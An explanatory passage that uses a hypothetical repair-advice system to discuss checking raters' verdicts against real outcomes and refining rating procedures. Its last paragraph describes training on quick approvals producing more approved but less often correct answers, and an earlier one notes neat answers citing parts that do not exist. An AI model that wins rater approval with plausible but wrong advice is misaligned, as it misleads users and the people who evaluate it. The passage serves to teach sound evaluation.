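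Comparing the verdicts with how the machines turned out gives the developer a stronger reason to trust the slower procedure more with this kind of advice. The slower rater's verdict matches the outcome 85 times out of 100, and the quick rater's only 68 times. A rater who approved every answer without reading it would also have matched 68 times, since 68 of the machines work. The quick verdicts are still somewhat informative, because 56 of the 76 approved answers led to a working machine, compared with 12 of the 24 rejected ones.

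The most useful answers for improving the quick procedure are the 14 that only the quick rater approved and that left the machine broken. Suppose 11 of them describe, in neat numbered steps, a part that the machine doesn't have. In a small-scale version of epistemic iteration, the developer can ask quick raters to check the names of parts, then test the new instructions on another 100 answers.

Agreement between the raters is less conclusive. Both approved six answers, but the owners' machines were still broken afterward. The manual may contain an error, an owner may have skipped a step, or another part may have failed in the meantime. The developer has to look into each case before blaming the raters.

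Raters shouldn't always be corrected to match the outcome either. Suppose the slower rater rejected the four answers in the third row because they told the owner to open the machine without unplugging it. That advice was bad even though the machines work and nobody got hurt. Defining a good answer as one that leaves a working machine would therefore make the same mistake with a different procedure. And if the owners had asked whether to repair an old machine or buy a new one, the raters might have disagreed about money and waste, and a record of which machines worked could not have settled that disagreement.

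Suppose the developer then trains the system on the quick verdicts and collects another 100 answers. The quick rater approves 90 of them, up from 76, but only 60 of those 90 lead to a working machine. The share of approved answers that work has fallen from 74 to 67 percent, although the rater is still just as careful. The 74 percent applied to the old system, so the developer has to check the machines again after each round of training.
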